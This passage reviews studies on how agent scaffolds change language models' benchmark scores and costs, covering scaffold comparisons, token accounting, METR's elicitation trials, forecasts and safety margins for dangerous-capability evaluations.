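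*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and another minimal scaffold, Pi, on 642 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, which did worst with Pi. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a similar Berkeley study in which seven models attempted 60 tasks three times each in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The scaffold changed pass rates by only a few points.

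### Scaffolds made by the model's developer

AI companies often tune a scaffold to their own models, which might help those models perform better. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in its maker's scaffold and twice in deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from different companies. The tasks came from private software projects and recent programming contests, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

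The maker's scaffold scored 1.25 points lower with Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5 (95% interval −4.4 to +6.9), so either scaffold could be several points better.

The result for Claude also depends on how timed-out attempts are graded. Each attempt had a 20-minute limit, and Arjmandi graded whatever the agent had produced by then. With Claude, deepagents reached the limit in 32 of 160 attempts, 11 of which still passed. The maker's scaffold reached it once, and that attempt failed. Under an earlier plan, all such attempts would have counted as failures, which would have put the maker's scaffold about 5.6 points ahead instead of slightly behind.

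Arjmandi chose the 80 tasks by running 256 in the two makers' scaffolds and keeping all 24 on which the two systems disagreed, 28 that both solved and 28 that neither solved. A larger share of these tasks are borderline than in ordinary work, so the averages may not apply elsewhere.

Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own scaffold, where it solved 21 of the 45 hardest tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the three general scaffolds. *SWE-Test* (2026), by contrast, found an advantage for makers' own scaffolds on a benchmark of discovering software vulnerabilities. Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its maker's scaffold and 3.7% in the neutral Terminus 2, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% in its maker's scaffold and zero in Terminus 2. These gaps are large in relative terms but are based on few successes.

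### Differences in cost

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can have very different running costs. Liu and Han ran GLM-5.3-Flash twice on the 45 hardest tasks in each scaffold. In the first run, the average cost per attempt was 1.81 yuan in Claude Code, 0.97 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.56 in OpenCode. In the second, the most expensive scaffold cost four times as much as the cheapest. Over both runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

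Most of the cost comes from text that the scaffold sends again at every step:

input tokens = number of steps × (fixed text + average history)

The fixed text, mainly standing instructions and tool descriptions, takes up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code also appears to keep more of the model's reasoning in the history. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code averaged 88 steps per attempt and 75,000 input tokens per step, a total of 6.6 million input tokens per attempt. OpenCode averaged 55 steps and 35,000 input tokens per step, a total of 1.9 million.

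A scaffold with less fixed text is not always cheaper to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and cost slightly more than Claude Code, which took 104. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs of the three scaffolds were within 10% of one another.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares three scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, using two models on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between pairs of scaffolds, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

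This ratio is probably much too high. By the published figures, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Even mini-SWE-agent started with about 1,400 in Liu and Han's study, and the number normally grows with the history. Goose's total therefore seems to leave out most of the repeated text, while OpenCode's includes it. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting may contribute, but they consider the ratio sound.

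Arjmandi made and corrected an error of this kind. Some software libraries include cached text (text the provider has already processed and bills at a lower rate) in the input count, and others report it separately. Arjmandi's program counted it twice for deepagents. After the correction, with Claude, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the maker's scaffold, down from 2.6 times in the first version of the paper. With GPT-5.5, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.2. The Claude figure is still uncertain because 58 attempts left no usage record. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which scaffold was responsible for the missing spending.

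### Gaps of more than 20 points

The largest difference comes from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tested general-purpose assistants on 350 programming tasks. With the same model, GLM 5.1, the assistant OpenClaw solved 19.3% of the tasks in one setup and 71.2% in another. The paper's first version reported 19.1% and 73.4%, which other papers still quote.

Both results used OpenClaw but differed in the adapter, the software that connects it to the benchmark. The bare adapter required the model to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to add and remove. A wrong line number is enough to make a patch unusable, and 69% could not be applied. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and produced the patch automatically. About 62% of the bare adapter's usable patches solved the task, so most of the 52-point gap came from the format.

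The paper's main experiment is a better test of scaffolds. It ran seven of them with three models, three times each, using full adapters. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was largest with Qwen 3.6-flash, at 24.3 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scores ranged from 71.5% to 81.7%, and DeepSeek's own scaffold came fourth with 76.5%.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared scaffolds on 106 offline tasks based on practical uses of agents. Liu and Han quote the paper's figure of a 23.8-point spread between six scaffolds. The scaffolds ran a pool of models, so this is not the spread for any single model. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting scores for each combination of model and scaffold instead of attributing them to the model alone.

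Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found large gaps with some of the strongest models then available. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and had five models attempt each question three times in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a basic loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting.
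- Planner-actor-rater, in which one copy of the model writes a plan, another carries it out, and a third checks the answer and can ask for more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes one plan and then follows it.

On the 86 harder questions, the results were as follows, leaving out attempts that a particular software error had ended:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
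|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 shrinks to 14 points if the attempts lost to the error count as failures. The error ended 43 of its 258 attempts with planner-actor-rater and 53 with planner-then-executor, but none with ReAct. Starace traces the error to attempts in which the software had removed older web results to save space. It therefore mostly affected long attempts, which were probably on harder questions. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

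ReAct also had different tools. It used a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Claude Opus 4.7's scores with those two scaffolds were only 1.3 points apart, so most of its gap between ReAct and the others comes from something ReAct lacked, which could be a separate plan, the search tool or both. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt across the five models, compared with 9 and 6 for the other scaffolds, possibly because a browser needs several actions to find what a search returns in one.

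Even with the same tools, a scaffold's design can affect accuracy a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about half as accurate with planner-then-executor as with planner-actor-rater, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor.

Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, mainly to control costs, which may have made a written plan more valuable than usual. Liu and Han found that reasoning can change the ranking of scaffolds. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 8 points higher in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code on their 45 hardest tasks, but 6 points lower with reasoning off. However, they ran each setting only twice.

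### Why the studies disagree

Small samples explain some of the disagreement. The table below gives the estimated gap between the best and worst scaffolds' scores if all the scaffolds were equally good. The estimates assume that 13% of tasks change outcome between identical runs, as on Liu and Han's hardest tasks.

| Study | Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs | Gap expected by chance | Reported gap for each model |
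|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 3 | 50 | 1 | 6 points | 2 and 8 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 | 642 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 3 | 391–445 | 1–2 | about 2 | 1.8 to 9.2 |
| Starace, harder questions | 3 | 86 | 3 | 2.7 | 6 to 28 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | 7 | 350 | 3 | 2 | up to 24 |

The estimates are rough because the flip rate varies with the model and the tasks. Chance could explain the accuracy gaps in Vats and Golev's study and the smallest gaps elsewhere, but not the gaps of 20 points or more.

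Several of the large gaps occur because a scaffold breaks down in some attempts. Claw-SWE-Bench's bare adapter is the clearest case. OpenCode had a similar problem in Liu and Han's offline tests because it downloads its search program on first use. Without that program, OpenCode scored 11 points lower with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han installed the program in advance for their main results.

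OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B may also result from a breakdown. OpenCode limits each model response to 32,000 tokens and did not ask the model to continue when a response reached this limit. On the larger task set, 34 of its attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts but told the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. Excluding the tasks on which either scaffold hit a limit or lost an attempt to a fault reduced OpenCode's deficit to Claude Code from 7.9 to 3.4 points.

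Attempts to fix the problem gave weaker evidence. Liu and Han had OpenCode retry 41 of the affected tasks, with and without Claude Code's instruction to continue. The success rate was 63% with the instruction and 59% without it. The difference was small because most retries never reached the limit. On a slightly different set of tasks, the number of successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit. Neither improvement was statistically significant.

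The choice of scaffolds to compare also affects the result. In Claw-SWE-Bench, the three best scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored within 2.1 points of one another, similar to what Liu and Han found for the same model with different scaffolds. A comparison of only those three would have suggested that the scaffold hardly matters. Including the other four widened the range to 10 points. One of them, GenericAgent, had the lowest score but cost $12 for the whole benchmark, compared with $36 for the highest-scoring scaffold.

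A scaffold that works well with some models may not suit another. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, even though it was the weakest scaffold for Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. *ANCHOR* (2026) compared OpenCode with Cline, another open-source scaffold for programming. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Cline. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested 18 combinations of scaffolds and lightweight models and found gaps of up to 44 points for a single model. No scaffold was best for every model. Effects in opposite directions partly cancel in an average over several models, so a developer who uses only one model could see a large effect even when the average is near zero.

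Weaker models might be more sensitive to the scaffold, as Yao and colleagues found. But on Starace's harder questions, the gap between scaffolds was slightly larger for the strongest Claude model than for the weakest.

The type of task may matter too. Arjmandi's overall difference of −1.25 points for Claude Opus 4.8 combines two opposite results:

| Tasks | Number | Maker's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference | 95% interval |
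|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 61 | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 points | −17.2 to −0.8 |
| Programming contests | 19 | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 points | +2.6 to +44.7 |

If this pattern is real, the neutral scaffold is better for maintaining existing software, and the maker's is better for writing short self-contained programs. The maker's scaffold did worse on all three software projects in the pool. However, Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and trying several divisions makes it more likely that one will show a striking contrast. The contest result is also based on only 38 attempts per scaffold, with 32 successes in the maker's and 23 in the neutral one. A test of whether the two types of task differ gave *p* = 0.003, but whether this remains significant after correction depends on how many other tests one includes. GPT-5.5's results don't help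 settle the question, because it solved every contest task in both scaffolds.

A scaffold built for a specific field could have a more predictable advantage. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on analyzing biological data that records where in a tissue each measurement comes from. The model scored 38.4% in a version of mini-SWE-agent, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold from Latch designed for this kind of data. Such a scaffold may add knowledge of the field as well as a better agent loop. If so, part of the gain comes from that knowledge and not only from eliciting what the model can already do.

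### What changing the whole scaffold cannot isolate

Even when one scaffold reliably outperforms another by a wide margin, a developer cannot tell from the scores alone which part of it to copy. A better tool could raise the score while a badly written instruction lowers it, and the comparison would measure only their combined effect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore argues for changing one component at a time inside a fixed scaffold.

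Public leaderboards are harder to interpret because their entries usually differ in more than the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, points out that published results on SWE-bench Verified can differ in model version, reasoning setting and number of retries. A scaffold with unreported retries could look better designed when it has only used more compute.

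Liu and Han tested a few components by running Claude Opus 5 in modified versions of Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks:

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks solved out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, three runs | 36, 35, 35 |
| Without file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 |
| Without the command line | 34 |
| Release from a year earlier | 34 |

The model did about as well with either set of tools removed, apparently because it could do the same work with the other set. A comparison like this can make each tool look unnecessary even if removing both would leave the agent unable to change any files. The old release cost less than half as much per attempt, largely because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default.

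Comparisons on programming tasks may also miss tools that matter for other work. Almost all of these studies used tasks with automatic tests or short factual answers, where an agent can do well without seeing how a page looks. A scaffold that cannot turn slides into images might score just as well on SWE-bench Verified but still produce decks with text running off the edge.

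## Whether the gains last as models improve

A developer who spends months on a scaffold needs to know how much of the gain will remain with the next model. OpenAI's checking prompt, for example, would only lengthen the instructions for a model that already inspected its slides. The best evidence comes from tests that make the same kind of change to models of different ages or strengths.

### METR's trials in 2024 and 2026

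METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an early test with GPT-4 in March 2024. It used 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server, copying a simple online game or answering questions that required web research. The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI's post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions), completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. The June 2023 release, which had gone through post-training, completed 30% in the same scaffold.

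METR then kept that release but gave the agent better prompts and tools for editing files, browsing the web and viewing images. The final version also generated eight possible actions at every step and executed the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model, a copy of the agent's own model, on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the success rate to 38%.

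The 8-point gain was not statistically significant. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval of about ±8.5 points around the gain, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points.

OpenAI's post-training, by contrast, raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR spent only a day or two looking for a good prompt for the raw model, so the test probably exaggerates the effect of post-training. It may also understate what scaffolds can do, because METR left many known techniques untried and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service. Two other scaffolds, the open-source agents AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

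In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex would beat its own general scaffolds. It compared them by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's own scaffold was the basic ReAct loop. For GPT-5 it was Triframe, which goes through three stages before every action:

1. An adviser, which is a separate call to a model, suggests a strategy.
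2. Several actors, working in parallel, each propose an action.
3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare all the proposals, and the scaffold executes the one with the highest rating.

To measure the uncertainty, METR drew many random samples from the results and recalculated the time horizons for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

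METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR therefore compared each company's product with the scaffold that seemed stronger for its model, which meant Claude Code against ReAct and Codex against Triframe. The products were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for use with a person watching. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. In one task, Opus 4.5 could query a function only a limited number of times, and in several Claude Code runs it used up most of the queries with a script that never printed the answers.

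METR expects that a few changes, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, would help the products moderately. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, could plausibly do much better in Codex, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Too small a token budget is a less likely explanation, at least for Claude Code, because raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

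The two trials do not establish a trend, because METR used different models, tasks and measures in each. The second shows that by early 2026 a leading model could perform about as well in a simple loop as in a product that the model's maker had optimised for it.

### A forecast that expected scaffolds to matter more

A February 2025 prediction by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, shows how quickly the value of a scaffold can change. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python, a file editor and a 50-message limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in this scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best published scaffold for that model.

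They then forecast scores in two steps. The first predicts the rating of the best models from their release date, using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The second predicts the benchmark score from the rating with an S-shaped curve, which flattens as scores approach 100%:

rating = *c* × release date + *d*

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × rating + *b*))

They fitted the second step twice. The low-elicitation fit used only results from their simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation fit added the best published results. For January 2026, they predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. They expected a simple scaffold to reach 90% about two years after the best scaffolds.

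Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. This was 23 points above the low-elicitation forecast. In the experiment by Kwok and colleagues, adding two more models and an AI judge raised the score by only 1.4 points, to 78.2%. The forecast had allowed for a gain of 33 points from scaffolding.

One likely reason is that companies started training models to reason at length, which built some of the benefit of a good scaffold into the models. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for this and could be too conservative. Their limit of 50 messages may also have held back the models they tested.

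Contamination makes the comparison less reliable, because newer models may have been trained on some of the published fixes for SWE-bench Verified's bugs. A model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it even in a simple scaffold, which would raise its score there and narrow the gap with more elaborate scaffolds. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how well newer models can work without an elaborate scaffold.

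On GDPval, a benchmark of office work, changes to the prompt and scaffold added less than progress in models did. OpenAI's changes to GPT-5's prompt and scaffold added 5 points. In *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, 23 points above the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer a few months earlier.

These figures may overlap, because OpenAI could have trained its later models to check their files. The 23 points would then include some of the benefit that GPT-5 got from the prompt. A developer with a fixed model can also get the 5 points without waiting for the next release.

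### The case for giving the model more freedom

If newer models can plan and check their own work, a scaffold that does these things for them might hinder them. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that the fixed rules in a scaffold, a "crutch" for weaker models, are already a "cage" for the strongest ones. They apply computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that hand-built knowledge helps AI systems at first, but general methods eventually outperform it.

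Their scaffold, also called Freehand, has a prompt of about 200 words and a single tool, the command line. The model sets its own time limit for each command. It also edits the record of its earlier steps, keeping what it predicts it will need. Many other scaffolds automatically condense the record when it reaches a certain length. After every turn, a meter shows how much context, money and time the agent has used. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* that Freehand starts with about 350 tokens of fixed text, compared with 15,100 for Codex.

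Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon in Freehand and in each model maker's own scaffold. The five benchmarks covered command-line work, scientific computing, desktop tasks and other professional work. Freehand scored higher in all 11 reported combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 5.1 points, and cost 49% less.

If each combination were equally likely to go either way, 11 wins out of 11 would happen about once in 2,000 tries. The combinations share models and benchmarks, so they are not fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. However, Zeng and colleagues designed the winning scaffold, and they could have tuned it to this kind of test more closely than the general-purpose products were.

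The largest gap was on OSWorld 2.1, a test of desktop work. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand at $3.96 per task and 68.3% in Codex at $14.94. A developer could therefore run almost four attempts in Freehand for the price of one in Codex and use a judge to choose among them.

Having few tools does not explain the whole result, because Freehand also beat a scaffold that had only a command line but kept a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. Control over time limits and memory may therefore matter as much as the short prompt. Freehand takes decisions away from the scaffold but still supplies functions the model lacks, such as a meter of its spending.

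A small test by the company Workloft shows how a fixed rule can hurt agent performance. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) compared a scaffold modelled on Freehand with one that prescribed a workflow and stopped every command after 20 seconds. One of the eight tasks included a 35-second build. Agents in the strict scaffold spent eight to ten turns trying to get around the limit and passed in one of four attempts. Agents that could change the limit allowed more time and passed in all four.

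The agents passed every attempt at the other seven tasks in both scaffolds, so the test could not measure a difference in accuracy on ordinary work. The freer scaffold was 13% to 17% cheaper. The test also doesn't settle which scaffold works better with weaker models. Zeng and colleagues found that the makers' scaffolds did better than Freehand with lower-tier models. Alfred and Bob saw no such reversal with Claude Haiku 5.5, but their tasks were probably too easy to reveal one.

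Independent results on programming tasks also favour simple scaffolds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with Codex, OpenHands and Pi, using four models on 58 coding problems. The other scaffold did clearly worse than mini-SWE-agent in five of the 12 comparisons and clearly better in none. However, all three comparisons for each model use the same single mini-SWE-agent run, so one lucky run could make all three other scaffolds look worse.

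A developer's experience supports this. *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes rebuilding a scaffold every few months to find which parts are no longer needed. In the latest version, Schmid removed every tool except the command line and a media file viewer, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. An agent making a slide deck would still need the viewer.

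### Whether the benefit falls steadily with model strength

Freehand's reversal with weaker models suggests that the value of a maker's scaffold should decline as models get stronger. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, checked this with data from Ramp, a company that sells finance software. Ramp had run coding agents both in their makers' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. micjm compared the change in each of 13 models with its score on the Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The models with the largest and smallest losses were:

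| Model | Intelligence Index | Maker's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Stronger models tended to lose less in the generic scaffold. The trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and ability accounted for about 30% of the variation in how much models lost.

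Model strength leaves much of the variation unexplained. Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, yet one lost less than a point and the other nearly ten. The company behind the model may matter more than its strength. The two strongest models in the table are from Anthropic, and two of the three largest losses are for OpenAI models. Thirteen models are too few to separate the effect of ability from differences in how companies train their models and design their scaffolds.

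In other studies, the gains do not shrink steadily as models improve. On the harder GAIA questions, the most capable model gained the most from the scaffold, although Starace had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to it. Even the cautious estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 is a gap of 14 points, though differences in tools may explain part of it.

Whether a scaffold's benefit lasts as models improve may depend on the task. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison by Hu and colleagues, who tested mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode with ten models. As models became more capable, the benefit of the more elaborate scaffold shrank for fixing reported bugs but grew for open-ended work on whole software projects. Bug reports often come with a clear test of success, and companies have trained their models heavily on such tasks. Open-ended projects are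 longer and leave more for a scaffold to organise.

Results on reproducing scientific code also suggest that the gains don't shrink as models improve. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) compares Claude Code with CORE-Agent, a general scaffold from Princeton University, using three Claude models on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Code's advantage was 17.8 percentage points (about 8 tasks) with Claude Sonnet 4, 24.4 (about 11) with Sonnet 4.5 and 35.6 (about 16) with Opus 4.5.

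METR found no advantage for Claude Code with the same model, Opus 4.5. This may be because the tasks were different, or because Claude Code was compared with a different scaffold. METR's scaffold was a simple loop that leaves most decisions to the model. CORE-Agent may have held back newer models more than older ones, which would explain part of Claude Code's growing advantage over it. If so, the result would fit Zeng and colleagues' argument better than it first appears to.

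Weaker models do not always benefit from more structure either. *It's Not the Capability* tested six models from four levels of ability in light, balanced and strict scaffolds, and found no consistent relationship between a model's ability and the amount of structure that suited it best. Each model attempted each of 24 tasks once per scaffold, for 432 runs in total. One task is therefore worth about 4 percentage points of a model's score in each scaffold, so modest differences between neighbouring levels of ability could be chance.

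These studies support a narrower claim than Freehand's slogan. On programming and command-line tasks, the strongest models often do at least as well with few fixed rules as with more. They can still gain a great deal from a scaffold on long or open-ended work, or when the alternative scaffold does not suit them.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Scaffolds change even faster than models. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that some open-source coding agents had more than two releases a day. Most of these agents update themselves or press users to update, so users may blame the model when a new scaffold release makes the agent worse.

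To test whether this work improves results, the researchers ran the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding scaffold. The model attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each release, for 3,500 attempts in total.

The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend (rank correlation 0.21, *p* = 0.23). But average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8% and the agent took 18% more turns, and these two increases compound.

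Some updates suddenly changed token use. Version 0.1.5, released one day after version 0.1.4, included rewritten search tools. The success rate stayed at 26%, but token use rose by 52%. The project's automated checks did not flag this because they tested whether the software ran correctly, not how an agent performed with it.

Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and some of the best came from early releases. Much of this spread is probably chance. When the researchers repeated attempts, about 12% had a different outcome, close to the 13% that Liu and Han found. At that rate, each release's score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and among 35 equally good releases, the best score would exceed the worst by about 10 points on average. The observed range was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but an early peak of 39% is weak evidence that the early releases were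 the best.

The study shows that developing a scaffold for a long time does not necessarily raise a model's score. It used the same model throughout, so it does not directly test whether stronger models need less scaffolding. Later releases of the scaffold might have suited newer Qwen models better, and some features may help with tasks other than bug repair.

### What training can replace

Some of a scaffold's advantages come from guidance that a model can learn to do without. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that post-training now teaches agents much of what scaffolds for machine-learning work used to supply, such as how to decide what to try next, recover from a failed step and recognise when a result is good enough. The paper presents this as an idea for future research.

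Researchers can measure how far training replaces guidance by testing a model before and after training, each time with full and with minimal guidance:

guidance gap = score with full guidance − score with minimal guidance

*TeachRSI$^2$* (2026) reports such a test for an agent that works with images and text. Both versions of the scaffold had compatible tools, but the minimal one left out the task-specific advice. Training raised the score with the minimal version by 8.1 points, from 42.05% to 50.13%, and narrowed the gap between the two versions' scores by 1.6 points.

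Training raised the score without guidance by 8.1 points and the score with full guidance by about 6.5, so the gap between them narrowed by about 1.6 points. If training had taught the model only what the guidance already supplied, the score with full guidance would have stayed the same and the gap would have narrowed by all 8.1 points. Only about a fifth of the improvement therefore replaced guidance, and the rest added to it. In this experiment at least, the scaffold kept most of its value as the model improved.

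Other advantages come from additional computation. A scaffold can call a model many times and store information between calls, so the system can work through more steps than a single call can. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) concludes that training cannot completely move a scaffold into the weights of a model of the same size, and gives a formal reason why such a model may fail to learn what the scaffold does.

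Best-of-N sampling can still help as models improve, because a stronger model can still produce both good and bad attempts for the judge to choose between. The gain in percentage points usually shrinks, since there are fewer failures left to prevent, but the share of failures removed can grow. In the earlier theoretical example, a judge choosing among four attempts removed 31% of failures when the agent succeeded 50% of the time and 47% when it succeeded 90% of the time. Selection could therefore be worth more with the stronger model where failures are expensive.

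It is often hard to tell whether a gain comes from better guidance or extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested two nearly identical prompts for a Codex-based agent. The new prompt added a stop-and-report rule and raised the average score in all four settings of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and mixed. The agent also used more tokens with the new prompt.

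The same study found that GPT-5.6 Sol still did better with procedures written by a developer, even though it had the information and tools to create similar ones itself. The researchers could not determine whether scaffolds helped by improving tool use, adding computation, or both.

Access to new information is the hardest advantage for training to replace, because training cannot supply today's exchange rate or a picture of a slide the agent has just finished. Better models may benefit more from this access, because they are more likely to notice a fault in the picture and fix it.

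*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) draws a similar distinction for agents that work on mathematics. Detailed instructions that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve. The value of limiting each agent's context and dividing roles between agents does not obviously depend on how strong the model is. A task longer than the context window will always need some scaffold.

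This suggests that some of the three changes in the GDPval experiment will stay useful longer than others. The checking prompt is the most likely to become unnecessary, because models can be trained to check their work without being told. Its first part, which gives rules about fonts and hyphens, could become outdated even sooner if a model or program stops making those mistakes. Choosing among four attempts should keep removing some failures as long as the attempts vary and the judge can tell better ones from worse ones. Permission to fetch files will still matter for tasks that depend on something outside the container.

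### What risk assessments have to allow for

Companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, before deciding which safeguards the models need. If the testers use a poor scaffold, they may conclude that a model is safer than it is. People who later misuse it can try other prompts, tools and numbers of attempts without training a new model.

METR's example protocol for such evaluations therefore suggests a safety margin for abilities that further work could bring out. The developer might improve the agent before the next round of tests, or an outsider might, particularly after stealing the model's weights. The 2024 trial was an attempt to estimate how large this margin should be.

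Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it could pass 40% of a set of tests, and the model scores 30%. Adding the 8 points that METR gained through better elicitation gives 38%, still below the limit. But METR's result is also compatible with a gain of 16 points, which would take the model to 46%. An 8-point margin would cover the best estimate but leave out much of the uncertainty. METR also warns that its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which elicitation could improve more because companies may have trained models less on them.

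Davidson and colleagues proposed a way to express such gains in terms of training. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement:

score with the enhancement at compute *C* = score without it at compute (gain × *C*)

For example, suppose a score rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A scaffold that adds 6 points then raises the score as much as doubling the training compute would, so its compute-equivalent gain is 10^(6/20), or about 2. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of more than 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed, and more than 20 for some.

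This measure is useful for policies that require new tests when a company trains a larger model, because a better scaffold can have the same effect as a larger training run without changing the weights. But a single figure can mislead, since Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a scaffold's effect depends on the task and the model. A safety margin based on last year's model may therefore be too large or too small for the next one.

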